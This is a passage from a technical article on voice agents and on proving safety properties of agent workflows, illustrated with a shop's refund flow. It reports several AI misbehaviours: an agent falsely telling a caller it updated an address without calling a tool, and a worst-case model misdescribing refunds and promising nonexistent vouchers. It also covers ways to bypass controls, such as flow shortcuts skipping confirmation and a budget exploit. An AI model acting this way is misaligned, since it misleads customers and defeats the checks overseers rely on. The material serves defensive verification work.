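The shop also needs a safe message to send when drafts keep failing the check. After two failed attempts, for example, the runtime could discard the draft, send the literal message "I'll pass you to a colleague who can answer that," and transfer the customer. Staff would sometimes receive harmless questions, but no reply that had failed the check would reach the customer.

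## What changes when the conversation is spoken

A chat agent can easily hold a reply until it passes a check, but on a phone call the customer hears silence during the wait. Callers also interrupt, talk to other people in the room and read out order numbers over bad lines. How well a flow handles these problems depends partly on how developers connect the audio to the model.

### Two ways to build a voice agent

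The older design is a chain in which speech recognition turns the caller's audio into text, a text model generates a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends a chain to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages. The application can run a policy check before the text model responds and generate speech only once it has an approved answer.

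The newer design, a speech-to-speech model, takes in audio and produces audio with no text stage. According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, this shortens the delay and gives the model the caller's tone and inflection. A chain normally loses the tone, so a sarcastic "great" reaches the text model as an ordinary one. A speech-to-speech model receives the sarcastic tone but may still treat the word as agreement.

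Changing steps is simple in a chain because the runtime already sends the text model its instructions and tools with every request. Speech recognition and synthesis don't change, and the caller doesn't notice the switch.

A speech-to-speech model instead works in a session, a connection that stays open for the whole call. The provider's server holds the instructions, the tools and the conversation, while audio flows in both directions. To move to another step, the runtime needs a command that changes the session during the call, and providers differ in which changes they allow.

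### Whether a flow can run on a speech-to-speech model

As of October 2026, Pipecat's flows don't support speech-to-speech models, including Gemini Live, OpenAI Realtime, Ultravox and Nova Sonic. Pipecat's stated reason is that flows rewrite the model's context and tools during a session, and "those APIs don't expose that."

That reason doesn't match OpenAI's documentation. An application can update most settings of a Realtime session at any time, including the instructions and tools. The main exception is the voice, which is fixed once the model has spoken. The application can also set the tools for a single response and choose which parts of the conversation the model considers. Microsoft's Voice Live service also lets an application change the tools during a call and delete items from the conversation.

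A developer could therefore run the shop's flow on OpenAI Realtime like this:

1. Leave speech detection on but turn off automatic responses. Otherwise the model may answer with the previous step's instructions.
2. When the caller finishes speaking, request a response with the current step's instructions and tools.
3. If the model calls a tool, run the handler and update the step.
4. Request another response with the new step's settings.

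OpenAI notes that turning off automatic responses gives more control but adds some delay. Pipecat may have other reasons to leave these models out, such as the work of supporting each provider's sessions separately.

Pipecat's reason is better supported for Gemini Live. A reply on Google's developer forum, in *Unable to update gemini live session configuration without closing the existing session*, says that developers have to supply the tools when they create a session and start a new one to change them. According to the thread *Gemini3.1 live preview model drops mid conversation for odd seconds*, LiveKit, another framework for voice agents, logs a warning that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live won't apply new instructions, context or tools until the next session. But Google's own Firebase documentation, in *Gerenciar sessões da API Live*, has sample code that sends a new system instruction during a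 session, though not yet in web apps. Google has since released a newer model, so developers should test what theirs accepts. If the tools can't change during a session, the shop has to offer all four throughout the call and let the handlers reject early requests.

OpenAI's GPT-Live, which reached developers in September 2026, uses a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes reasoning and tool calls to a separate text backend. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, an application can add instructions for the voice model during a call but cannot replace the original ones. Pipecat therefore holds any change to the system instruction until the next session. Applications can, however, change the backend's instructions and tools during a call, or use their own workflow as the backend.

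| Design | Instructions during a call | Tools during a call |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | New with each request | New with each request |
| OpenAI Realtime | Replaceable | Replaceable |
| GPT-Live's voice model | Can be added to | Used only through the backend |
| GPT-Live's text backend | Replaceable | Replaceable |
| Gemini Live | Depends on model and library | Need a new session |

If the shop put its refund flow behind GPT-Live's voice, the flow would still control the tools, so draft_refund would remain unavailable before propose. But the flow would have much less control over the wording, because the voice model decides when to consult the backend and OpenAI trains it to paraphrase the results it speaks. The templated question about a $34 refund might come out in different words, and the voice model could promise a voucher without consulting the backend at all.

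### Misheard names and numbers

Suppose a caller reads out a ten-character customer code, and the system hears each character correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole code right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

So the system would get at least one character wrong for about 18% of callers. With a four-digit order number, that would fall to about 8%. To get all ten characters right in 95% of calls, the system would need to recognize each one correctly about 99.5% of the time.

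Real errors aren't independent. A bad line or an unfamiliar accent affects the whole code, so mistakes tend to cluster in the same calls. More callers therefore give the code without errors than the formula predicts, but callers who fail once are more likely to fail again.

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia et al., 2026) tested five speech-to-speech systems on simulated phone calls and found that they misheard about one spoken credential in six overall. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate, at 10.4%, while its smaller version had 20.2%. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026), a similar benchmark, authentication was the main obstacle in the failed calls that the researchers examined. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter.

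The flow limits the harm from these errors but doesn't prevent them. A misheard email address usually fails the identity check, which leaves a genuine customer stuck in the identify step. The shop could have code transfer the caller after two failed attempts, since a third may well fail too. A misheard order number is riskier because it may match another of the caller's orders, and the caller then has to catch the mistake when the agent reads the details back.

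The shop can also avoid speech for these values. *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (Dhagat, Dabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that gets the caller's phone number from the call itself and checks it against the bank's records. Sensitive tasks also require a PIN, which the caller can speak or enter on the keypad, and keypad entry bypasses speech recognition. When testers gave wrong PINs, the agent denied access and ended the call, which would be harsh on a customer whose spoken PIN it had misheard.

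### A disclosure that the caller talks over

The agent begins, "This call may be recorded for quality and—" and the caller says, "Hi, my kettle's broken." If the agent stops to listen, the rest of the notice never plays. The flow has still passed through the notice step, so the log may show the notice as delivered.

OpenAI warns against relying on such a log. When an application sends GPT-Live an instruction to speak a disclosure, the acknowledgment shows only that the session accepted the instruction. OpenAI advises developers to check the wording and the playback before marking the disclosure delivered. If the wording must be exact, the application can play a recording and control the model's speech while the recording plays.

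A notice that stopped halfway shouldn't count as delivered, because the caller never heard the rest. It's less clear whether a notice counts if it played in full while the caller was talking. The legal answer depends on the rule that requires the notice, but the shop can set a strict standard of its own. Code could set a gate variable only after the recording has played to the end without the caller speaking, and block verify_identity until then. If the caller talks over the notice twice, the runtime could transfer the call.

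In Dhagat and colleagues' study, the bank's phone system plays its recording notice before it connects the agent, so a caller can't get the agent to change the subject halfway through the notice. The notice tells callers to hang up if they don't consent. But a caller who talks through it may not hear that choice, so staying on the line is weak evidence of consent.

An interruption can also leave the full notice in the conversation history, so the model may later behave as if the caller had heard all of it. Microsoft's Voice Live has a command that truncates the agent's message, which an application could use to remove the words that never played.

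### A "yes" meant for someone else

In the confirm step, the agent asks whether to refund $34 for the kettle. Just then, someone in the caller's kitchen offers tea, and the caller says "Yes, please" to the tea. The draft refund matches what the agent asked, and the system has detected a clear yes, so it issues the refund.

Ray and colleagues tested how often voice agents ignore sounds that need no response, such as coughs, "mm-hmm", and remarks to other people. In realistic audio, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 ignored 6% of them, Google's model 54% and xAI's 57%. In one call, Gemini Live was confirming an exchange when the customer told someone else, "Give me a moment." The agent stopped and answered, "Sure, take your time."

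Bhosale and colleagues found that newer models still had trouble ignoring distracting sounds. GPT-Realtime-2.1 ignored 41% of them and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ignored 74%. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic ignored at least 96% in every setting, but it completed only about 1% of its tasks, and an agent that rarely acts will rarely react to the wrong sound. These scores cover many kinds of sound, so they don't measure how often a stray "yes" would release a payment.

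A caller may answer the agent with "yes", pause, and then add "but not the toaster." GPT-Live sends its transcript in fragments that don't mark the end of a turn, so the application has to decide when the caller is done. If it acts on the first fragment, it may pay out before the caller excludes the toaster. Waiting longer reduces that risk but slows every confirmation.

The shop could ask callers to press 1 to confirm a payment, since a spoken "yes" may be meant for someone else in the room. Callers who can't use the keypad could say a specific phrase instead, such as "refund the kettle."

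The shop also needs to handle callers who change their minds. With GPT-Live, interrupting the agent's speech doesn't stop work in the backend. If a caller says "no, wait" just after confirming a refund, the agent may stop talking while the refund still goes through, unless the shop's code cancels it.

### The delay that checks add

If the stages of a chain run one after another, the caller's wait is roughly

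T = t_end + t_rec + k × t_model + t_tools + t_check + t_syn

Here t_end is the time to decide that the caller has finished speaking, t_rec is the time for speech recognition, and k is the number of model calls. The remaining terms cover the tools, any checks, and the start of the synthesized speech. When the caller gives the kettle's order number, k is at least 2, because the model first requests lookup_order and then generates the reply.

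The bank's agent took an average of 1.12 seconds to respond audibly after the caller stopped speaking. A check that added one second would nearly double that wait, and the in-car checker that Bouchekir and colleagues built added 16 seconds.

OpenAI argues in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) that each handoff in a chain adds delay. OpenAI sells the alternative, but the point is sound. Developers can shorten the wait by starting speech synthesis before the text model has finished its reply, but then the caller may hear the first sentence before the full reply has been checked.

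GPT-Live presents a similar choice. An application can check the transcript while the agent speaks, which adds no delay, but the caller may hear a promise of a $10 voucher before the check detects it. The application can instead hold the audio until the check passes, which makes the caller wait.

Literal messages avoid this delay because the shop can record them in advance and play them without calling a model. An agent can also fill a pause with "I'm checking", but OpenAI advises developers to measure the time until that phrase separately from the time until the caller gets a useful answer.

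### How well voice agents complete tasks

τ-Voice, published in March 2026, has 278 customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model plays the caller and speaks through a synthesized voice. At the end of each call, software compares the database with the correct result, and a model checks whether the agent told the caller what it should have. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, make no background noise and don't interrupt. The realistic condition adds varied accents, noise, dropped audio and interruptions.

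| System | Text | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | – | – |
| xAI voice model | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI voice model | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google voice model | – | 31% | 26% |

Speech wasn't the only reason for the gap. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't, did only slightly better in text than xAI's model did in clean audio. In the shop's tasks, varied accents lowered the success rate by 10 points on average, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4. The effect of accents ranged from 1 point for Google to 18 for xAI. Ray and colleagues treat these figures as indicative because the accents were synthetic.

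Some failures were not caused by mishearing. One agent told the caller, "I've updated your shipping address," without having called any tool. A chain could prevent this by playing a templated message only after the update succeeds.

The March scores are already out of date. Sierra's update *𝜏-voice* reports that xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 67% in April, 29 points above the best realistic score in the original paper. Sierra, where most of the benchmark's creators work, credits the model's added reasoning. The testing firm Artificial Analysis got 52.1% for the same model on the 278 tasks, according to besthub.dev's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. That difference is a reason not to read much into small gaps between systems.

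DuplexWorld, from August 2026, is harder. Its scores come from 3,825 simulated conversations in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and street navigation. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 again did best, completing 49.0% of tasks, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 43.3% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at 39.8%. GPT-Realtime-2.1's completion rate ranged from 20.0% in banking to 67.4% in travel, and its estimated chance of completing the same task in all of three attempts was 21.2%.

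Newer models have since appeared. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra as its backend, ranked first on Tau3, which covers τ-Voice's three fields and banking. *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) reported the same month that Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scored 82.6 on Artificial Analysis's Speech to Speech Index and GPT-Live-1 scored 81.5. Grok Voice 3.0 passed both companies' models in October, according to *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026). An index score isn't a share of completed tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the τ-Voice or DuplexWorld figures.

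None of these benchmarks appears to test agents that run inside a flow. τ-Voice gives every model the same system prompt for the whole call. DuplexWorld builds some rules into its tools, so certain unsafe actions are impossible, but it doesn't divide the call into steps. Comparisons between chains and speech-to-speech models are also scarce. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses recordings of real people, included one chain among its six systems, but that chain's text model was the much older GPT-4o. Sierra's software can also test chains, but the company's update doesn't compare them with speech-to-speech models.

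The bank's phone agent comes closer, because Dhagat and colleagues built it in Dialogflow CX and required the PIN check before sensitive tasks. Callers completed 90% of their tasks, and the agent handled 95% of interruptions correctly. But much of the agent consists of playbooks, which are written instructions for a language model. Neither the bank study nor the oral exam run in ElevenLabs' workflows included a version without the flow for comparison.

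Flows may help on calls. In text-based tests by Balaji and colleagues, step-by-step control helped mainly when a tool failed or the customer lacked information, and a misheard email address causes that kind of failure when the agent looks up the customer. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to run the same spoken tasks through one chain with the flow and one without it.

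## What a reviewer can prove from the flow and the tool list

A reviewer can prove that some outcomes are impossible with a static check, which uses the flow and the tool list without running any conversations. The shop's refund flow has only six steps, nine transitions and four tools, so a reviewer can check every route through it. To measure how often the flow helps, the reviewer could run the same calls with and without it.

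### Assuming the worst of the model

Nobody can list everything a language model might do, so a static check assumes that the model may do anything the runtime permits, including the most harmful thing, at every opportunity. The reviewer then works out what could happen under that assumption. Metere (2026) makes the assumption explicit in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treating the model as an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle" that can affect the world only through tool calls that the runtime intercepts.

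In this worst-case reading, the reviewer ignores the prompt, because instructions can't rule out any behavior. The reviewer also assumes that customers may say anything and that any lookup may succeed or fail. The reviewer can therefore rely only on the transitions, the tool lists and the handlers' code.

If the handler for draft_refund checks only the $100 limit, this is about the worst conversation the shop's flow permits. The customer with the cracked kettle lid passes the identity check. The model looks up the toaster order, drafts a $100 refund, describes it to the customer as $34 for the kettle, and treats the customer's "hang on" as a yes. The runtime pays out $100, and the model's closing message promises a voucher that doesn't exist.

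That conversation is very unlikely, but even then the model couldn't refund $101 or pay out before reaching the confirm step. A reviewer who can prove those two limits doesn't have to estimate how persuasive a customer might be.

### Searching the graph

Most static checks use a search that begins at the first step and keeps adding the steps that permitted transitions lead to:

R₀ = {identify}

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {s′ : (s, s′) ∈ T for some s in Rᵢ}

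Here T is the set of transitions, and the search stops when a round adds nothing new. In the shop's flow, the first round adds find_order and transferred. The next three rounds add propose, confirm and done, one per round. The search has reached all six steps, so the developer hasn't left any of them unconnected.

A reviewer can also check whether the conversation can end from every step. The software searches backwards from the two end steps, done and transferred, and again finds all six steps. The shop's flow passes because the customer can be transferred from any of the four working steps. Those four steps would still pass if a developer deleted the transition from confirm to done, although no customer could then get a refund. The forward search would reveal the mistake because it would no longer reach done.

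Neither search guarantees that a conversation will end, because the model could keep asking for the order number forever. Code can prevent that by transferring the customer after a set number of turns.

To prove that no refund skips confirm, the reviewer deletes confirm and its four transitions and searches again. The five remaining transitions lead to find_order, propose and transferred, but not to done. Any route to done that avoided confirm would still be there after the deletion, so no such route exists. This flow is small enough for a reviewer to do the whole proof on paper.

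The same method works for tools. The shop offers draft_refund only in propose. The transition from identify to find_order opens only when verify_identity succeeds. If the reviewer deletes that transition, the search reaches only identify and transferred, so the model can't draft a refund before a successful identity check.

A reviewer needs to search all the routes, because a model that can't take one may take another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a study in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than one task in 20 both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

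### A shortcut for small refunds

Suppose a manager thinks customers shouldn't have to confirm trivial amounts. A developer adds a transition from propose to done for refunds under $20, and the runtime submits the draft on the way. The reviewer deletes confirm and searches again, and this time the search reaches done. Because the software records how it got to each step, it can return the offending path:

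identify → find_order → propose → done

The search ignored the $20 condition, so it treated the new transition as always open. This can cause false alarms when a condition would block the path in practice. Here the alarm is justified because the model supplies the amount. It could draft a $19 refund for the kettle and pay it out without asking the customer.

If the manager accepts that risk, the rule becomes "no refund of $20 or more without confirm." To check the new rule, the search must track the amount as well as the step. Two ranges are enough, under $20 and $20 or more, because no transition depends on anything finer. The shortcut accepts only drafts under $20, so with confirm deleted, the search never reaches done with a draft of $20 or more. The proof would fail if the model could change the amount after the runtime compared it with $20, so the runtime must submit the same stored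 draft that it compared.

### Rules about the order of events

Deleting a step shows whether every route passes through it, but some rules concern what happens between steps. Suppose a developer makes lookup_order available in confirm because customers sometimes ask about another purchase at that step. Every route to done still passes through confirm, but the model can now draft the kettle refund, look up the toaster, and mistake a "yes" about the toaster for agreement to the refund. The shop therefore wants a rule that no lookup may happen between the last draft and the submission.

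A reviewer can express this rule as an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states and changes state when certain events occur:

| Current state | draft_refund succeeds | lookup_order succeeds | Refund submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ready | Ready | Not ready | Violation |
| Ready | Ready | Not ready | Ready |

The automaton starts in the state "not ready". The software now searches pairs (s, q), where s is the step of the conversation and q is the state of the automaton. If an event e takes the conversation from s to s′, the next pair is (s′, δ(q, e)), where δ(q, e) is the table's entry for state q and event e. With six steps and three states, there are at most 18 pairs.

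In the original flow, the search reaches eight pairs, and none of them is a violation. When lookup_order is added to confirm, the search finds a path that breaks the rule. The draft takes the conversation to (confirm, ready), the lookup takes it to (confirm, not ready), and the customer's yes then causes a violation. The developer can fix this by removing the tool from confirm or by making any lookup there send the conversation back to propose for a new draft.

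### What the proof covers

The results for the original flow are:

| Claim about one conversation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund skips confirm | Proved | Transitions |
| No draft comes before a successful identity check | Proved | Transitions and tool lists |
| No refund exceeds $100 | Proved | The handler rejects larger drafts, and the runtime submits only drafts |
| The customer gets at most one refund | Proved | The runtime submits on the way into done, which has no exit |
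| The refund is for the right order | Not proved | The model supplies the order number |
| The agent's statements are true | Not proved | The model writes them |
| The customer really agreed | Not proved | Something has to interpret the reply |

The shop can strengthen some of these results by changing the code. If the handler checks the refund amount against the order, a refund on the toaster can't exceed its $60 price. If the customer confirms with a button, the reviewer can prove that someone clicked it, though not that they read the question.

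The limits apply to each conversation separately, so a customer who starts 50 conversations could collect up to $5,000 unless the handler also counts earlier refunds on the same order. A reviewer could easily miss this because the flow describes only one conversation.

An agent that transferred every customer to a human would also satisfy all four proved claims. Metere acknowledges that a more elaborate method has a similar gap because it doesn't cover the model's freedom to refuse to act.

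### Checking workflows automatically

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a tool that runs such searches automatically. It reads workflows written in four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK), converts each into a graph, and runs six checks:

1. The start leads to every end.
2. Every step that the start leads to can reach an end.
3. Every step that isn't an end has an exit.
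4. Every transition out of a branching step has a condition.
5. The graph contains at least one step that involves a person.
6. Every tool step names its tools.

One of their examples is an agent that sorts and answers email. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those replies are never sent. A test would reveal this only if it included a normal-priority message, while the check for exits finds it immediately and returns the path to the dead end.

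The check for a human step is weak because one human step anywhere in the graph satisfies it. The shop's transferred step would count if it were labeled as human, even though nobody there approves refunds. Agentproof also has an optional, stricter version that deletes all the human steps and then searches for a route to a sensitive tool, much as the reviewer did with confirm.

To check rules about order, Agentproof combines the graph with an automaton. Developers write each rule in one of seven forms. All 15 of the researchers' rules fit these forms, but the researchers wrote both the rules and the forms. None of the forms directly expresses "no refund before an identity check". The closest, "a until b", requires a to be true at every step until b happens, but a can't be a negative condition such as "no refund".

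A rule's name can also imply a stronger guarantee than its definition provides. The "Deploy approval" example requires an approval to follow each deployment, but as the paper defines this form, a violation occurs only if a second deployment starts before any approval. A program that deploys once and never gets approval would therefore pass.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural defects and ten had no human step. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so these counts don't show how common the problems are in real systems. A missing human step also isn't always a mistake. The researchers counted one of the ten as a false alarm and reported 75% precision for this check after excluding arguable cases, which implies that three were clear violations and six were arguable.

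The study shows that searching every path can catch violations that random test runs miss. The researchers also generated ten random runs of each workflow, and in one workflow none of the ten took a path, found by the search, that broke a rule about reviewing emails.

### Defects in real projects

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 agent frameworks for *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*. They traced 783 to the way a workflow was put together. Only about a quarter of these bugs were visible in the shape of the graph. The others depended on how the steps behave, for example when two parallel steps overwrite the same stored value. These are counts of reported bugs, so they don't show what share of workflows have such bugs.

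The researchers then collected 135 reproducible bugs, each with its fix. The frameworks' own validators caught none of them. The researchers' analyzer, APSIS, caught 84% and raised false alarms on 8% of the fixed versions. When it checked only the graph's shape, it caught 50%. Three language models asked to review the same workflows caught 77 to 88% of the bugs, but they also reported problems in 49 to 67% of the fixed versions. Developers would probably soon ignore a reviewer that raised so many false alarms.

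APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 open-source repositories. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer, much like the shop's shortcut around confirm. Another had a limit on the number of loops in its code, but the program could never reach it.

### Extending an agent that has passed review

Concordat, the Python library from the airline experiment, checks a flow when a developer defines it. The flow must have at least one end, no exits from its ends, and a destination for every permitted action. Every step must be reachable from the start and able to reach an end. If a flow fails, the error message names the steps at fault.

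A flow can satisfy all of these conditions and still remove a safeguard. Sikaroudi gives the example of a RefundAgent that checks the customer's identity, proposes a refund and asks a human to approve it. A developer extends it into a FastRefundAgent, which inherits everything and adds a tool called instant_refund that jumps to the end. The new flow is well formed, but it bypasses the identity check and the approval.

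Concordat catches this by comparing the new agent with the original, called its parent. It searches every possible run of the new agent and keeps a set K of the steps where the parent could be at that point:

- If the new agent takes an action that the parent also has, K becomes the set of steps that this action leads to from the steps in K. If the set is empty, Concordat rejects the new agent.
- If the action exists only in the new agent, K stays the same.
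- If the new agent enters a step that the parent also has, that step must be in K. K then shrinks to that one step.

After instant_refund, the new agent is at the refunded step, but K still contains only the parent's start. Concordat rejects the class and prints the route the parent requires. It also rejects any extension that turns a human decision into an ordinary tool call.

The comparison covers the order of steps but not what the tools do. Suppose a developer adds a tool called goodwill_credit that pays the customer $20 and leaves the conversation at the start. This extension passes under Sikaroudi's definition because the parent could also be at the start. An extension that rewrote verify_identity to always return true would pass too. Someone still has to review the code of each new or changed tool.

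### Assuming that the model does its job

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes nearly the opposite of the worst case. The system uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and has three layers. The lowest layer checks the structure of the workflow, including whether each step reads only values from an earlier step or the initial input.

The middle layer gives each step conditions that must hold before and after it. It assumes that the model carries out each step correctly whenever the conditions before it hold, then proves that every step will get what it needs. For example, the shop's propose step needs the price of the order, so the check would fail if find_order stored only the order number, however good the model was. The top layer examines records of runs to find steps where the model didn't do what the proof assumed, partly by using another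 language model.

A workflow that passes the middle layer makes sense as written, but an unreliable model could still misuse it. Wang and colleagues note that a workflow that fails may still produce correct answers. Averaged over five models, passing workflows scored 14.8 percentage points higher than failing ones on programming tasks and 9.1 points higher on questions about AI papers. Each comparison used only three passing and three failing workflows. The results suggest that the checks can help developers write better workflows, which is a different benefit from limiting the damage a model can do.

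A language model wrote the conditions in these experiments. People found mistakes in 36 of 1,460, and correcting them changed none of the results. But translation into formal language can be much less accurate: Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2% of language models' translations of plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If the shop has a model translate its refund policy into rules, a person who knows the policy should check the rules. Otherwise the software may correctly prove a rule that the shop never intended.

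### When a proof applies to the running agent

The searches prove facts about a graph. For those facts to apply to the agent that customers talk to, four conditions have to hold:

1. The graph contains every move that the program can make.
2. The runtime enforces the graph.
3. The handlers do what the reviewer assumed.
4. Nobody has changed the flow, the tools or the handlers since the review.

A reviewer can get a complete graph much more easily from a flow written as data, such as a Pipecat configuration file, than from one written in Python, where the graph, in Pipecat's words, "exists only as the code that constructs it."

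In LangGraph, a step's code can choose the next step even if no transition between them has been declared. According to LangChain's *How to combine control flow and state updates with Command*, developers have to list the possible destinations in the function's return type for the graph to show these transitions. If a developer forgets one, a reviewer who searches the graph could wrongly conclude that the agent can never make that transition.

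Other platforms mix the two approaches. PolyAI, a voice-agent company, stores a flow's configuration and steps in files, but Python functions can jump to another step or flow. A reviewer who reads only the configuration could miss those jumps.

Software that builds the graph automatically may also rely on guesswork. By default, Agentproof treats a LangGraph step as human if its name contains "human". It would wrongly count a step called human_resources_lookup and miss a human approval step called manager_signoff. Xavier and colleagues validated the conversion on 27 small test cases but haven't measured how well it works across the range of real projects.

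When software can't determine where a handler leads, the safe choice is to assume the worst, as APSIS does. In the shop, assuming that draft_refund could lead anywhere would add a route to done that skips confirm, so the proof would fail even if the code never took that route. With flows that exist only as code, developers therefore risk missing transitions or raising false alarms. Concordat offers a compromise. Developers write the agent in Python but declare in which step each tool is available and where it leads. The library builds the graph from those declarations and enforces it during the conversation.

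The runtime may not perfectly enforce even a complete graph. In a flow written as data, Pipecat rejects a handler that tries to return its own next step. But the handler also receives the flow manager, whose set_node_from_config method moves the conversation directly, so a reviewer should search the code for that method. The enforcement software can also have bugs. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts when one agent gave another part of its budget, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing over work.

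The handlers need a separate review because a graph shows only their names and where they lead. Metere proposes analyzing scripts separately from the model. Without running a script, software computes a set that includes every effect the script could have, such as writing a file or contacting a server, and compares that set with the script's declared permissions. For the shop, this analysis could show that lookup_order never changes a record, but not that verify_identity compares the customer with the right account.

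Finally, the flow can change after the review. A Pipecat flow written as data can come from a database, so people can edit it without deploying new code. A manager could add the $20 shortcut, and the next customer would get the new flow. Xavier and colleagues recommend running Agentproof as a required check when deploying code, but a database edit may bypass that check. Some frameworks also let a program change its own graph while it runs, and the earlier proof then no longer applies.

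The shop can close this gap by running the checks every time someone saves the flow. Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps, so they are fast enough for this. Metere's method also signs the evidence, and the runtime rechecks it at startup. The shop could similarly store a hash of the reviewed flow, tool lists and handlers, and refuse to start a conversation if the hash no longer matches. Switching to a new language model doesn't invalidate the proof, because the worst-case reading didn't rely on the old one, but the shop would have to repeat its test conversations.

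## What only test conversations can show

The shop's proof doesn't show whether the agent refunds the right order, tells the truth or understands the customer's confirmation. Those depend on what the model does in practice, so the shop has to run test conversations and count the mistakes. Hiring people for hundreds of these is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second language model play the customer.

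### How a test conversation works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern that most later tests follow. Each task has a database, a policy for the agent and an instruction that only the simulated customer receives. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. When the conversation ends, software checks that the agent returned the water bottle and changed nothing else in the database. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts she asked about.

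This check is fast and needs no human judgment, but it works only if each task has a single right result. To find ambiguous instructions, the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those that agents rarely passed.

The shop could write a similar test for the kettle. The simulated customer's instructions would describe a kettle with a cracked lid (order 4471) and a toaster that arrived late (order 4417), and would tell the customer to ask for a refund only on the kettle. The database should end with exactly one refund, of $34 on order 4471. The agent would fail the test if it refunded the toaster, even though the flow permits that refund.

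Each test has to run several times, because the same agent can handle the same customer well once and badly the next time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that passes six of eight runs has an estimated 75% chance of passing once, but only a 21% chance of passing four times out of four.

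### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models were easier to serve than the people.

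The transcripts suggest why. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1%. People were polite in 15.3% of their turns, and GPT-4o in 49%. Simulated customers also tended to give a full name, email address and order number at the start, whereas a person might only ask for help with a return. When the customer gives all these details at once, the conversation doesn't test whether the agent asks for a missing order number. Prompting one simulated customer to act more like the people made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6.

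The model that plays the customer also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A shop that compares two versions of its agent therefore needs to use the same customer model for both.

Simulated customers can still look convincing. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), raters with experience in service jobs gave simulated complainants an average of 4.12 out of 5 for realism across 200 conversations. This is compatible with the other results, since a transcript can look natural even if the customer was unusually easy to help. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions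 hold.

### Mistakes in the database check

The software that scores a conversation can also be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced one such mistake through 4,320 runs. τ-bench's scoring function works out the expected result by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution in it, then leaves the database in that state. τ-bench's own software records the agent's result first, so it isn't affected. Chen's software scored each run again after the conversation had ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself.

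By that count, agents succeeded in 94.3% of runs. When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls in a clean database, the figure fell to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which one came first. A shop can guard against this kind of mistake by giving its checker results known to be wrong, such as a refund on the toaster, and making sure it rejects them.

According to *J-tau* (2026), τ-bench also still contains faulty tasks after revisions, some that no agent can solve and others that have more than one right result.

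### The right result by the wrong process

A final database does not record whether the agent asked before it acted. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a τ-bench task even if the customer never explicitly confirmed the return it issued. A grader has to read the transcript and the tool calls to measure whether the agent followed the required process. Code can check the order of events, but checking what a sentence means usually takes another language model, called a judge.

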